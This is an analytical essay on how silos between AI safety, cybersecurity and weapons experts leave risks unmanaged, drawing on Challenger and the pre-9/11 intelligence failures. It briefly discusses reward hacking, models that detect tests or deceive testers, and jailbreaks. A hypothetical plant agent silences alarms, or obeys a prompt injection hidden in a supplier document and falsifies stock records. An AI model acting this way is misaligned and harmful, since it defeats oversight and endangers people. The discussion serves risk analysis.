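# Disciplinary silos between AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons experts as a source of unmanaged risk

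## The three expert communities and what each counts as a risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the research and policy field concerned with harm that AI systems themselves cause, including by acting against their developers' intentions, and often with deliberate misuse as well. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from attackers. Weapons experts design, operate, guard, regulate or try to limit nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Members of the three fields mostly train separately, work for different employers and follow different rules about what they may tell outsiders.

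Some dangers concern all three communities. A thief may copy an AI model to get help with a weapon, and software increasingly runs the machinery that contains dangerous substances. Critics argue that nobody is responsible for such dangers when experts work in silos, meaning groups whose knowledge, methods and responsibilities are separate from those of others working on connected problems. How much harm silos do is disputed, partly because the three communities mean different things by "risk".

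### AI safety

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear behind AI safety to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in a 1960 essay that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. A field formed around that fear only after 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is making paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. The harm in his example comes from a machine carrying out its instructions too well, without malice or malfunction.

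In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned this philosophical worry into a list of engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises the five problems: harmful side effects; "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the job; supervision of work too large for people to check in full; safe exploration by a system that learns through trial and error; and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. All five concern accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

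Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and who came to rank human extinction among the most important things to prevent. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) calls the result an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues found that this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and prize competitions. Their typical recruit is a student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company because of it, and keeps reading the same forums after work. They argue that outsiders need to understand how the community combines moral conviction with factual claims before they can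 evaluate the claims. That seems right, although a study of how people came to believe something cannot settle whether they are mistaken.

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on an effective altruism forum, counted about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The largest technical teams it listed were at the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40. The true total is higher, perhaps much higher, because the count covers mainly organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety. Commenters pointed to Chinese institutes and university researchers that it missed.

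Most of these people work for AI companies or for non-profits that depend on few donors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, one foundation, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. In the article, researchers described a habit of publishing quickly on preprint servers and the forum LessWrong, often without peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes three months, which is a very long time in AI.

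AI safety researchers need to show something unusually hard to prove. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts their task with ordinary AI research, where a team demonstrates that a system can do something. A safety researcher has to give grounds for believing that a system will never do something, even when a user provokes it or it meets conditions that no one tested. If a model scores 99.9% on a safety test, the 0.1% of failures therefore matter more than the successes. An advanced model may also behave well because it has detected the test. Navaie checked ten published papers against these demands. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim. The sample is tiny and was coded by one person. Navaie's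 confidence interval allows that as many as 28% of papers in the field might cite such a check, which would still make the practice uncommon.

Secrecy is recent in AI safety, where the forums are open and their users like to argue in public. From around 2022, Transformer reports, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee described reviewers who cared more about how a paper would look than whether it was correct. Safety researchers also choose to withhold some findings because the knowledge could help somebody do harm, a risk they call an information hazard.

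### Cybersecurity

Computer security began as a military problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace its start to the time-sharing systems that engineers built in the 1960s. Early machines ran one person's program at a time, but time-sharing let many people work at once from separate terminals, with everybody's programs and data in the same memory. The armed forces worried far more than universities did about one user reading another's files. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told a computing conference that programs, and by extension their users, "must be considered to be hostile".

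That sentence is still a fair summary of how security people think. Peters wanted the operating system to stop each user's program from reading memory outside its own area as well as from writing there, because on a military machine that memory might hold classified material. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported that whenever the government had sent a "tiger team" to get round the controls of an existing system, the team had succeeded. (Practitioners now call this red teaming: testing a plan, organisation or system by having people play the adversary.)

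Military sponsors hoped for mathematical proof that a system was secure, since no one could test a large operating system exhaustively. But verification was slow. On one early project, skilled specialists verified between two and six lines of code a day. For its top grade, the Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation standard, known as the Orange Book, required proof that the design matched a formal model of security, but did not require proof that the program matched the design. Officials planned a higher grade to close that gap but never added it.

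In practice, the field has settled on a different sort of evidence, a successful attack. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technical expertise at Cornell University, pointed out how odd this is in an interview for Human Centered's *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise*. Security experts cannot prove that a system is secure, so they show their skill by breaking into things, as if a doctor showed competence by breaking a patient's arm. *Measuring Risk* (Slayton, 2015) describes how regulators in the 1970s and 1980s pressed for numerical risk analysis as a mark of objectivity and control, while practitioners disputed the numbers. Practitioners still dispute them today.

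Cybersecurity experts also expect some attacks to succeed. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell graduate student had released as an experiment, spread out of control and halted much of the early internet. The officials in charge knowingly decided against strict controls, which they thought would stifle a network they wanted to keep changing, and set up emergency response teams to clean up after future incidents. Slayton disputes the common view that the internet's designers had simply not thought about security. A security manager today can do the job well despite an intrusion every month, whereas an AI safety researcher who fears human extinction is trying to prevent an event that no one could clean up after.

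Nearly every large organisation employs somebody to work on cybersecurity. In a 2024 survey reported by Computer Weekly, the professional association ISC2 estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million, or some 5,000 people for each one in the AI safety tally. This ratio overstates the difference, because the cybersecurity figure includes everyone who keeps a company's network running, while the AI safety tally is made up largely of researchers and policy staff. On a like-for-like count, cybersecurity would still be far larger.

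Cybersecurity has been divided over secrecy from the beginning. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a conflict inside the NSA between codemakers, who classified everything, and the newer computer security staff, who had academic habits and needed to publish. Some of the newer staff asked why anyone should hide the details of a system once they had proved it secure. Today many researchers report flaws privately to the supplier and publish them after they are fixed. Intelligence agencies and brokers, however, collect flaws that the supplier does not know about, and their collections attract thieves.

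### The weapons community

The weapons community spans many disciplines. It includes warhead designers, soldiers who guard depots, treaty lawyers and toxicologists, and some members spend their careers trying to abolish the weapons that others build. Its modern form dates from the Second World War and the American atomic bomb project. Slayton recounts that physicists then became the scientists governments most wanted to hear from.

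Governments employ most weapons experts, directly or through contractors. In the United States, the Department of Energy oversees the laboratories that design nuclear warheads, and the armed forces hold the finished weapons. Other experts work for international inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate.

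Depending on their job, weapons specialists worry about accidental detonation, theft, unauthorised launch or a state secretly building weapons. They rely mostly on physical evidence. American designers exploded nuclear devices to find out whether they worked until the country stopped testing in 1992, when they turned to simulation, laboratory experiments and the examination of ageing warheads. Inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, compare what entered a plant with what left it, and ask the operator to account for the difference.

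Weapons experts also consider intent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers use it today to make plastics. The molecule is the same, so an inspector has to judge the amount, the paperwork and the customer.

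Slayton's account of the American missile defence debate of the 1980s shows how hard it can be to reconcile this way of reasoning with that of computer specialists. President Reagan had proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. Physicists who examined the plan assumed that every component would work perfectly, then calculated the limits that geometry and the laws of nature would still impose. Computer scientists argued that the components would not work perfectly, because software never does until people have used it in real conditions, which in this case meant a nuclear war. Policymakers gave the physicists more weight, partly because laws of nature seemed final, while software faults could be dismissed as problems that engineers would solve with more effort.

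Secrecy is strictest in the weapons community. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone has the idea, whether or not that person works for the government. Even an official with a high general clearance needed a separate clearance to read nuclear weapons information. The 1970 report of a task force on military time-sharing, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware, applied this and other existing rules for paper documents to computers. The computer security field therefore adopted the weapons community's compartments early on, while many of the people who now build AI models have never held any clearance.

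| | AI safety | Cybersecurity | Weapons community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Philosophical worry about superhuman machines, around 2000; engineering agenda from 2016 | Shared military computers in the 1960s | Wartime weapons projects, later arms control |
| Main employers | AI companies, non-profits, a few state institutes | Nearly every large organisation | Governments, their contractors, inspectorates |
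| Typical fear | A capable system does what nobody intended | An intruder steals, alters or disables something | Accident, theft, diversion, unauthorised use |
| Evidence | Experiments on models, forecasts, argument | A working attack; occasionally a proof | Physical tests, simulation, material accounts |
| Secrets | Open by habit, with company review and some self-restraint | Split between disclosure and hoarding | Classified by default, in compartments |

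### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety from security, although English speakers often treat the words as synonyms and many languages have a single word for both. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define safety work as work to prevent harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security work as work to prevent harm that adversaries do to the system. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure. If a stranger corrupts the car's training data, that is a security failure, which may also cause the car to hit a pedestrian.

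The two call for different mathematics. A safety engineer can often treat the world as a source of varied but indifferent conditions, and look for the design $\theta$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

Here $x$ is a situation drawn from the range $D$ that the system will meet, and $L$ measures the damage. A security engineer faces an opponent who looks at the design and then picks the worst available attack $a$:

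$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a} \; L(\theta, a)$$

An attack that would never arise by chance adds nothing to the average, but it alone determines the result of the second formula. The attacker also changes tactics whenever the defender changes the design, so the problem does not stay solved.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. If static garbles a letter, the number the receiver computes will almost certainly differ from the one attached, revealing the error. But a forger can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To stop the forger, the sender has to compute the number with a secret key. The checksum works well as a safety device, but no amount of testing against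 static would reveal that it provides no security.

Lin and colleagues, however, draw the line by intention. AI safety concerns unintended harm, and AI security concerns deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. This usually agrees with Qi and colleagues' definition, but the exceptions matter. If someone uses a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot past its refusals, to ask about bombs and receives a useless answer, Qi and colleagues still count the broken refusal as a security failure, even though no harm followed. Someone else might get good instructions simply by asking a chatbot that has no refusals. That user means harm but hasn't attacked the system, so the case fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions comfortably. A weapons specialist would worry about this second case most.

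A model that deceives its testers is also hard to classify under both schemes. No outside attacker is involved, so it belongs to safety. But the model may adapt to the test, which is the situation the min-max formula describes.

Researchers and officials have not settled on either scheme. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated security as a field neighbouring AI safety. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems inside AI safety, while Qi and colleagues found a security writer who treats AI safety as part of AI security. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, an expert survey for governments, counts malicious use under safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine the simplest definition of AI safety, which covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think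 and talk in ways that conflict with this definition.

US research funders have treated AI safety and security as separate subjects. One National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such research under another heading. Qi and colleagues worry about how this division could affect legislation. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attackers, while officials with a background in, say, nuclear power take the term to exclude them. Security could then be left out of the law without anyone being careless. Nuclear negotiators have long handled safety and security in separate treaties, and the IAEA suggested in 2023 that the two communities would benefit from sharing more.

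### Hazard, threat and unmanaged risk

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whatever the cause. A tank of toxic gas is a hazard even when nothing is leaking and nobody is trying to release it. A threat is someone or something that may deliberately exploit a weakness in a system, such as a thief, a hostile state or a dismissed employee. Official usage is broader. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, and its entry for threat source includes situations that trigger a weakness by accident. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because it distinguishes deliberate threats from dangers that nobody intends.

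Risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. One of the definitions NIST lists is similar: the level of impact, given a threat's potential impact and likelihood. Likelihood is harder to estimate for deliberate acts than for mechanical failures. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from the record of thousands of valves, but last year's burglaries are a poor guide to which window a burglar will choose, because that depends on which windows the owner has locked. This is one reason to distrust a single figure that covers both kinds of event.

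A risk is unmanaged when no single group has the knowledge, responsibility and means to deal with it. Knowledge is an understanding of how the harm could come about, responsibility is a recognised duty to deal with it, and means are the authority, access, money and tools to do so. Some unmanaged risks are dangers that nobody has thought of. Others are dangers that one group understands, another is responsible for and a third could fix. Silos are a plausible cause only of the second kind. A managed risk can still end in disaster, since people with all three can act too late or choose badly.

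A chemical plant's owners might put an AI agent in charge of the controls. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and computers, with little supervision. This one would read temperatures and pressures, operate valves, order raw materials and keep the production records. The owners would tell it to produce as much as possible within set limits. During production, the plant would make and use up a poisonous intermediate such as phosgene.

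An AI safety researcher would ask whether the agent might pursue output in ways its owners never intended. For instance, it might learn that alarms interrupt production and find a way to silence them without lowering the pressure. A cybersecurity specialist would ask who could take over the agent. An intruder might steal an engineer's password, or use prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a supplier's document in the hope that the agent will read and obey it. A weapons specialist would look at what is in the pipes and ask how far a toxic release could spread and whether anyone could divert some of the material without the records showing it.

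Each of these questions is sensible, and a competent person can answer it. Suppose, though, that a hidden instruction causes the agent to send a little of the intermediate to the wrong place and adjust the records so that they balance. The AI safety researcher who tested the agent knows that models sometimes obey planted text, but is not responsible for this plant and has no access to it. The plant's security team is responsible for keeping intruders out and can disconnect the agent, but it is watching for stolen passwords and strange network traffic, and would see a trusted program making an ordinary change to a stock record. A chemical weapons inspector would recognise that the missing quantity is serious, but works from the altered records and has no authority over the software that writes them. Calculating how often the plant's equipment fails would not help much either, since no equipment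 has failed.

Telling the security team which chemicals matter would give it some of the knowledge it lacks. But if the production manager is still responsible for the stock records and thinks of them as accounting, the security team will know about a danger it has no duty to look for.

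## How warnings fail to reach the people who could act

At the imagined chemical plant, each expert lacked something that another had. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how real organisations get into this position. The British sociologist Barry Turner began this work by reading public inquiry reports on three large disasters and asking why nobody had seen them coming. He developed his answer into *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), whose main passages appear in a retrospective article, *Barry Turner*.

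Turner divided a disaster into stages. At the start, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions that suit those beliefs. During the next stage, which he called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misread them. In his three cases this went on for years. Some small event then sets off the disaster and exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought sound. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs and the danger looks obvious. Turner thought the last error before a disaster mattered little, because so much had already gone wrong.

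In Turner's account, people overlook warning signs for several reasons. They have fixed ideas about where danger lies, they may be occupied with a smaller problem, and they disregard complaints from outsiders. Safety rules go out of date, so people break them without anyone noticing. Many people are reluctant to fear the worst. Turner also thought power mattered, because powerful groups can decide which hazards officially exist.

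He wrote that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same considerations. This should worry anyone who hopes to abolish silos, because if he is right, people can divide up work only by agreeing to ignore most of what might matter, and some warnings will always be among the things they ignore.

For a warning from one group to lead to action in another, somebody has to notice the warning sign and be both willing and allowed to pass it on. The message has to make sense to its recipient after being summarised, and the recipient has to see it as their own business and have the means to respond.

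### Challenger: filtering and jargon

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the joint's early design. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, at first did not recognise the fault, then did not fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

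As the joint problems multiplied, NASA played them down in management briefings and reports. This can happen without anyone lying, because each layer of managers shortens the account it passes up and chooses what to leave out. A fault is easy to leave out when engineers have repaired it several times and the spacecraft keeps returning safely.

The day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to fly below 53°F. After a teleconference with Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the written advice, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent trouble with the booster seals. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all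 the facts. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that managed the countdown did not include one.

Rockwell, another shuttle contractor, thought that ice on the launch pad made the flight unsafe, but its warning was too vague for the officials to understand clearly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, apparently no one at the final countdown meeting asked each main contractor whether it favoured launching. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, complained about the number of people who had voted "maybe".

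The American sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she expected to find misconduct. Instead, as she recounts in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's documents in the National Archives showed her that a commissioner questioning a NASA manager had misunderstood the manager's language, and therefore how NASA made decisions. "Acceptable risk" sounds careless to an outsider, but an engineer may be using it to report the result of a formal review. Jargon that misled a commissioner who had plenty of time and the manager in the room could certainly mislead a busy official reading a summary.

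Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined them after each landing and fixed the problems they found, using a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. As the shuttle kept returning, damage that had once alarmed people came to seem normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

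Her other term, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation's structure keeps knowledge from people who need it, without anyone hiding it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, applies the term to poor communication within the layers of NASA's administration. The summary in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), published by an American health agency, instead describes knowledge scattered among silos and a tendency toward secrecy inside them. That wording blurs the difference between structural secrecy and secretive behaviour, which people can decide to stop. Structural secrecy can persist even among colleagues who are open with one another.

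### What the CIA and FBI knew before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, and the FBI, which investigates crime and gathers intelligence inside the United States, had both come close to two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. Two chapters of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, *The System Was Blinking Red* and *Foresight-and Hindsight*, reconstruct how this happened.

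In late 1999 the NSA intercepted messages about two men, Khalid and Nawaf, who seemed to be planning something. It could have found Nawaf's full name by searching its own database, but it saw itself as a service to other agencies and waited for one of them to ask. The CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa. It then lost him in Bangkok and did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist. In March a cable reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened it and did nothing, because the officer who had handled the case had moved to other work.

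Al-Qaeda bombed the American warship USS Cole in October 2000. In January 2001 an informant identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. The informant worked with both the CIA and the FBI, but the FBI agents investigating the bombing did not learn of the identification until after 11 September. The FBI agent and the CIA officer who met the informant were friends, so rivalry doesn't explain the failure. But the agent did not speak the informant's languages, meetings had to be short, and the officer usually did not translate. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the agent could not read.

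A CIA official on loan to the FBI, called "John" by the 9/11 Commission, said that in sports terms the CIA played "zone defense", watching a region, while the FBI played "man-to-man", following a person. In May 2001 John reread the old cables and concluded that something bad was going on. But his zone was Southeast Asia, and he never told his FBI counterpart that the men might be in America. Putting the two agencies' staff in the same office was not enough, since John already worked inside the FBI.

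On 11 June 2001, "Jane", an FBI analyst, and "Dave", a CIA analyst, met the Cole investigators in New York. Jane showed them three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. The agents asked why anyone had taken the pictures, why the CIA had followed these men and where the other photographs were. Jane had read NSA reports about the meeting, but they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she kept quiet. Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. He thought a CIA analyst had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, and Jane assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

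Senior officials also assumed that acting was someone else's job. In December 1998 George Tenet, the head of the CIA and nominally of all American intelligence, wrote a memo declaring war on al-Qaeda and demanding that his staff spare no resources. The NSA's director thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that the memo was for the other agencies. When the 9/11 Commission asked who had been responsible for managing the Mihdhar case, the CIA's head of operations replied, in effect, that everyone had been. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient while no doctor is in charge.

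Secrecy rules also hampered agencies that might have tightened security at home. On 5 July 2001 White House staff gathered officials from the immigration service, the aviation regulator, the coast guard and others to hear about the threat. Those present understood that they could brief their superiors but could not alert their field offices. The immigration representative asked for a summary that she could pass on and never received one. (Classified weapons knowledge creates the same difficulty for people who have to guard against its use.)

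### The wall and the August search

FBI agents called the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigations "the wall". It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets a special court authorise surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Courts read the law as requiring that the surveillance be primarily for intelligence, since the FBI might otherwise use it to avoid the stricter rules on criminal warrants. Prosecutors could therefore learn what agents had found through the surveillance but could not direct it.

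In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors and regulated how it did so. The procedures did not limit sharing between FBI agents, but the 9/11 Commission found that staff misread them almost at once. A Justice Department office made itself the gatekeeper and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it could not control what prosecutors heard. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe that they could not give criminal investigators anything learned through surveillance under these warrants, and later that they could not give them any intelligence at all.

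*Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004) traces the warning that stopped Jane from sharing the reports about Mihdhar to a separate origin. In December 1999 the Attorney General restricted the sharing of reports based on the surveillance of three people abroad. The NSA found it too troublesome to work out which reports the restriction covered, so it put the same warning on every report related to bin Laden. The restriction did not cover the reports about Mihdhar, and Jane could have asked for permission to share them in any case. The 1995 procedures did not apply either, although Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission that they had caused the failures. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that monitors official secrecy, quotes Grewe's conclusion that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared" and infers that changing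 the law might not fix the problem.

The information finally reached someone who acted on it in August 2001. John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur files again in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and saw at once what it meant. Mihdhar and Hazmi went on the watchlist three days later. The 9/11 Commission wrote that good people can overcome bad structures but should not have to.

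On 28 August Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She marked it "Routine", which gave the office thirty days to respond. One of the Cole agents read it and wanted to join the search. Jane told him the wall forbade it and that he must destroy his copy. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". He could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and Grewe found that Jane had already obtained permission to share the NSA reports with criminal agents. The search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on arrival, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

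### Signals, noise and hindsight

Telling the story in this order makes the failure look absurd, an effect that Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, warned against. She separated signals, the information that points to a coming attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Signals are easy to pick out after the event, but beforehand they are obscure and have several possible meanings.

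There was a great deal of noise in 2001. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. Suppose that 20 reports out of 100,000 concern the real plot, and that a very good analyst flags 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged report is a real one is then

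$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 99{,}980} \approx 0.018$$

or less than one in fifty. The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real, and sharing every report with every agency would increase each analyst's pile.

Some of the famous clues to the September 11 attacks look weaker when examined closely. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. Managers at headquarters did not see it before the attacks. But the agent was worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot.

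The June meeting is stronger evidence. The Cole agents asked for the missing information at the time, in almost the right words, so it was clear even without hindsight that they would have used it. Mary's discovery is similar evidence. Several people at the CIA had opened the same cable in March 2000 and seen nothing in it, but Mary, an FBI analyst looking for links to America, understood it immediately. She had some advantages, though, because the Cole bombing and a summer of warnings had come in between.

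Even so, better sharing might not have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that watchlisting alone would probably have failed, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when some of its people could not enter the country. Investigators who started looking in late August would have needed luck as well as skill to find them. But both men had used their real names, and their arrest might have disrupted the plan.

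The American sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, pointed out that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. Any large organisation would look full of ignored memos if investigators read all its files. Finding a silo after a disaster therefore does not show how often silos lead to disasters, and this limitation applies to every case in this field.

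### A test for silos

These difficulties are a reason to be strict about when to blame a silo. It helps to start with one piece of information and one person who had the duty and the means to act on it. If nobody had the information, the cause was ignorance. If somebody else had it but it did not reach this person in a form they could understand, the cause was a silo. If it reached them and they decided not to act on it, the cause was their incentives or judgement, and I will call this case an override.

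The information also has to be decisive, meaning that it would probably have changed the decision at the time, even among all the other messages the decision-maker was receiving. The best evidence of this is a record of someone asking for the information or protesting at its absence. Where separate groups hold separate pieces, the test is whether a competent person with all of them would have seen the danger. A single disaster usually involves several handovers, and the missing information can be decisive in some but not others.

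| Information | Who could have used it | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' advice not to launch Challenger in the cold | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | They heard it and went ahead | Override |
| The same advice | Officials who made the final decision | They never heard it | Silo |
| Conclusive data on the seals at such temperatures | NASA and Thiokol | Nobody had any | Ignorance |
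| Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | The FBI's Cole investigators | They asked and got no answer | Silo |
| Suspicion that a flying student planned a hijacking | FBI headquarters | Staff heard it and doubted it | Override |
| Al-Qaeda's complete plan | All American agencies | Nobody had it | Ignorance |

The Challenger disaster is often cited as a case of poor communication, which describes only the last handover of the engineers' warnings. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that the engineers spoke up, but pressure at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from controlling the decision. They argue that a right to object achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive. In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, Boisjoly,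 Curtis and Mellican (2020) see an unresolved conflict between individual and organisational responsibility in the case of Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch.

It is harder to say whether the managers' motives or their judgement was at fault. Vaughan favours judgement, because the engineers lacked the data to convince the managers. Yet the managers asked for proof that the launch was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe, and people under pressure to launch have a reason to do that. The roles of incentives and judgement are clearer in another of Kroll and colleagues' examples. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rising rates set off the run that destroyed it.

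The flying student in the table was Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents in Minneapolis detained in August 2001. He could barely fly and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office had worded its warrant request to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. Headquarters still thought the evidence was too weak to apply for the warrant. On 13 September, the British government provided evidence that would have settled the matter, that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan.

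The same case also stalled at senior levels. Tenet received a briefing on 23 August under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered it the FBI's business and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September.

Blaming silos for a failure identifies where the information stopped but doesn't explain why people let it stop there. For a few weeks around the end of 1999, the same agencies shared information widely, even with local police and airport managers. Jordan had arrested al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, a customs officer had caught a man bringing explosives in from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport, and television news covered both stories heavily. Afterwards the agencies relaxed, but the warnings the NSA had begun putting on its reports during those weeks were still in place when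 Jane went to New York.

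## How separate risk analyses miss hazards or create them

At NASA and the FBI, some people saw the danger and tried to warn others. Other dangers go unnoticed because the analysts who should find them use a method that leaves them out. A team can overlook a cause that belongs to another field, or protect people from one danger in a way that exposes them to another.

### Fault trees and threat models

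Safety engineers have two standard ways of working out how a machine could hurt someone. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the components one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and trace what would happen next. In fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work out which failures could cause it, alone or together. They add the probabilities when any one of several unlikely failures would be enough, and multiply them when all of the failures have to happen.

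Both methods suit hardware. As Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains, hardware breaks down more or less at random, and engineers have measured how long parts last and how long repairs take. Multiplying the probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. For any two failures $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

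where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ once $A$ has happened. Engineers can write plain $P(B)$ there only if the first failure makes the second no more likely. Two valves wearing out in different parts of a plant come close to this. But somebody who has just disabled one alarm on purpose is very likely to disable the next.

Security teams use threat modelling, in which they list what they have to protect, who might attack it, how an attacker could get in and which defences would help. They usually aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, meaning that only authorised people can read it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is there when people need it. Because the model covers only attacks, it leaves out hazards that involve no attacker, such as a worn valve.

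Security teams also rank software flaws with scoring systems, the best known of which is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Its base score for a flaw in a controller is the same whether the controller runs a bakery oven or a tank of phosgene. Users can adjust the score for their own site, but they need to know what the equipment contains to do so.

### Adding an intruder to the calculation

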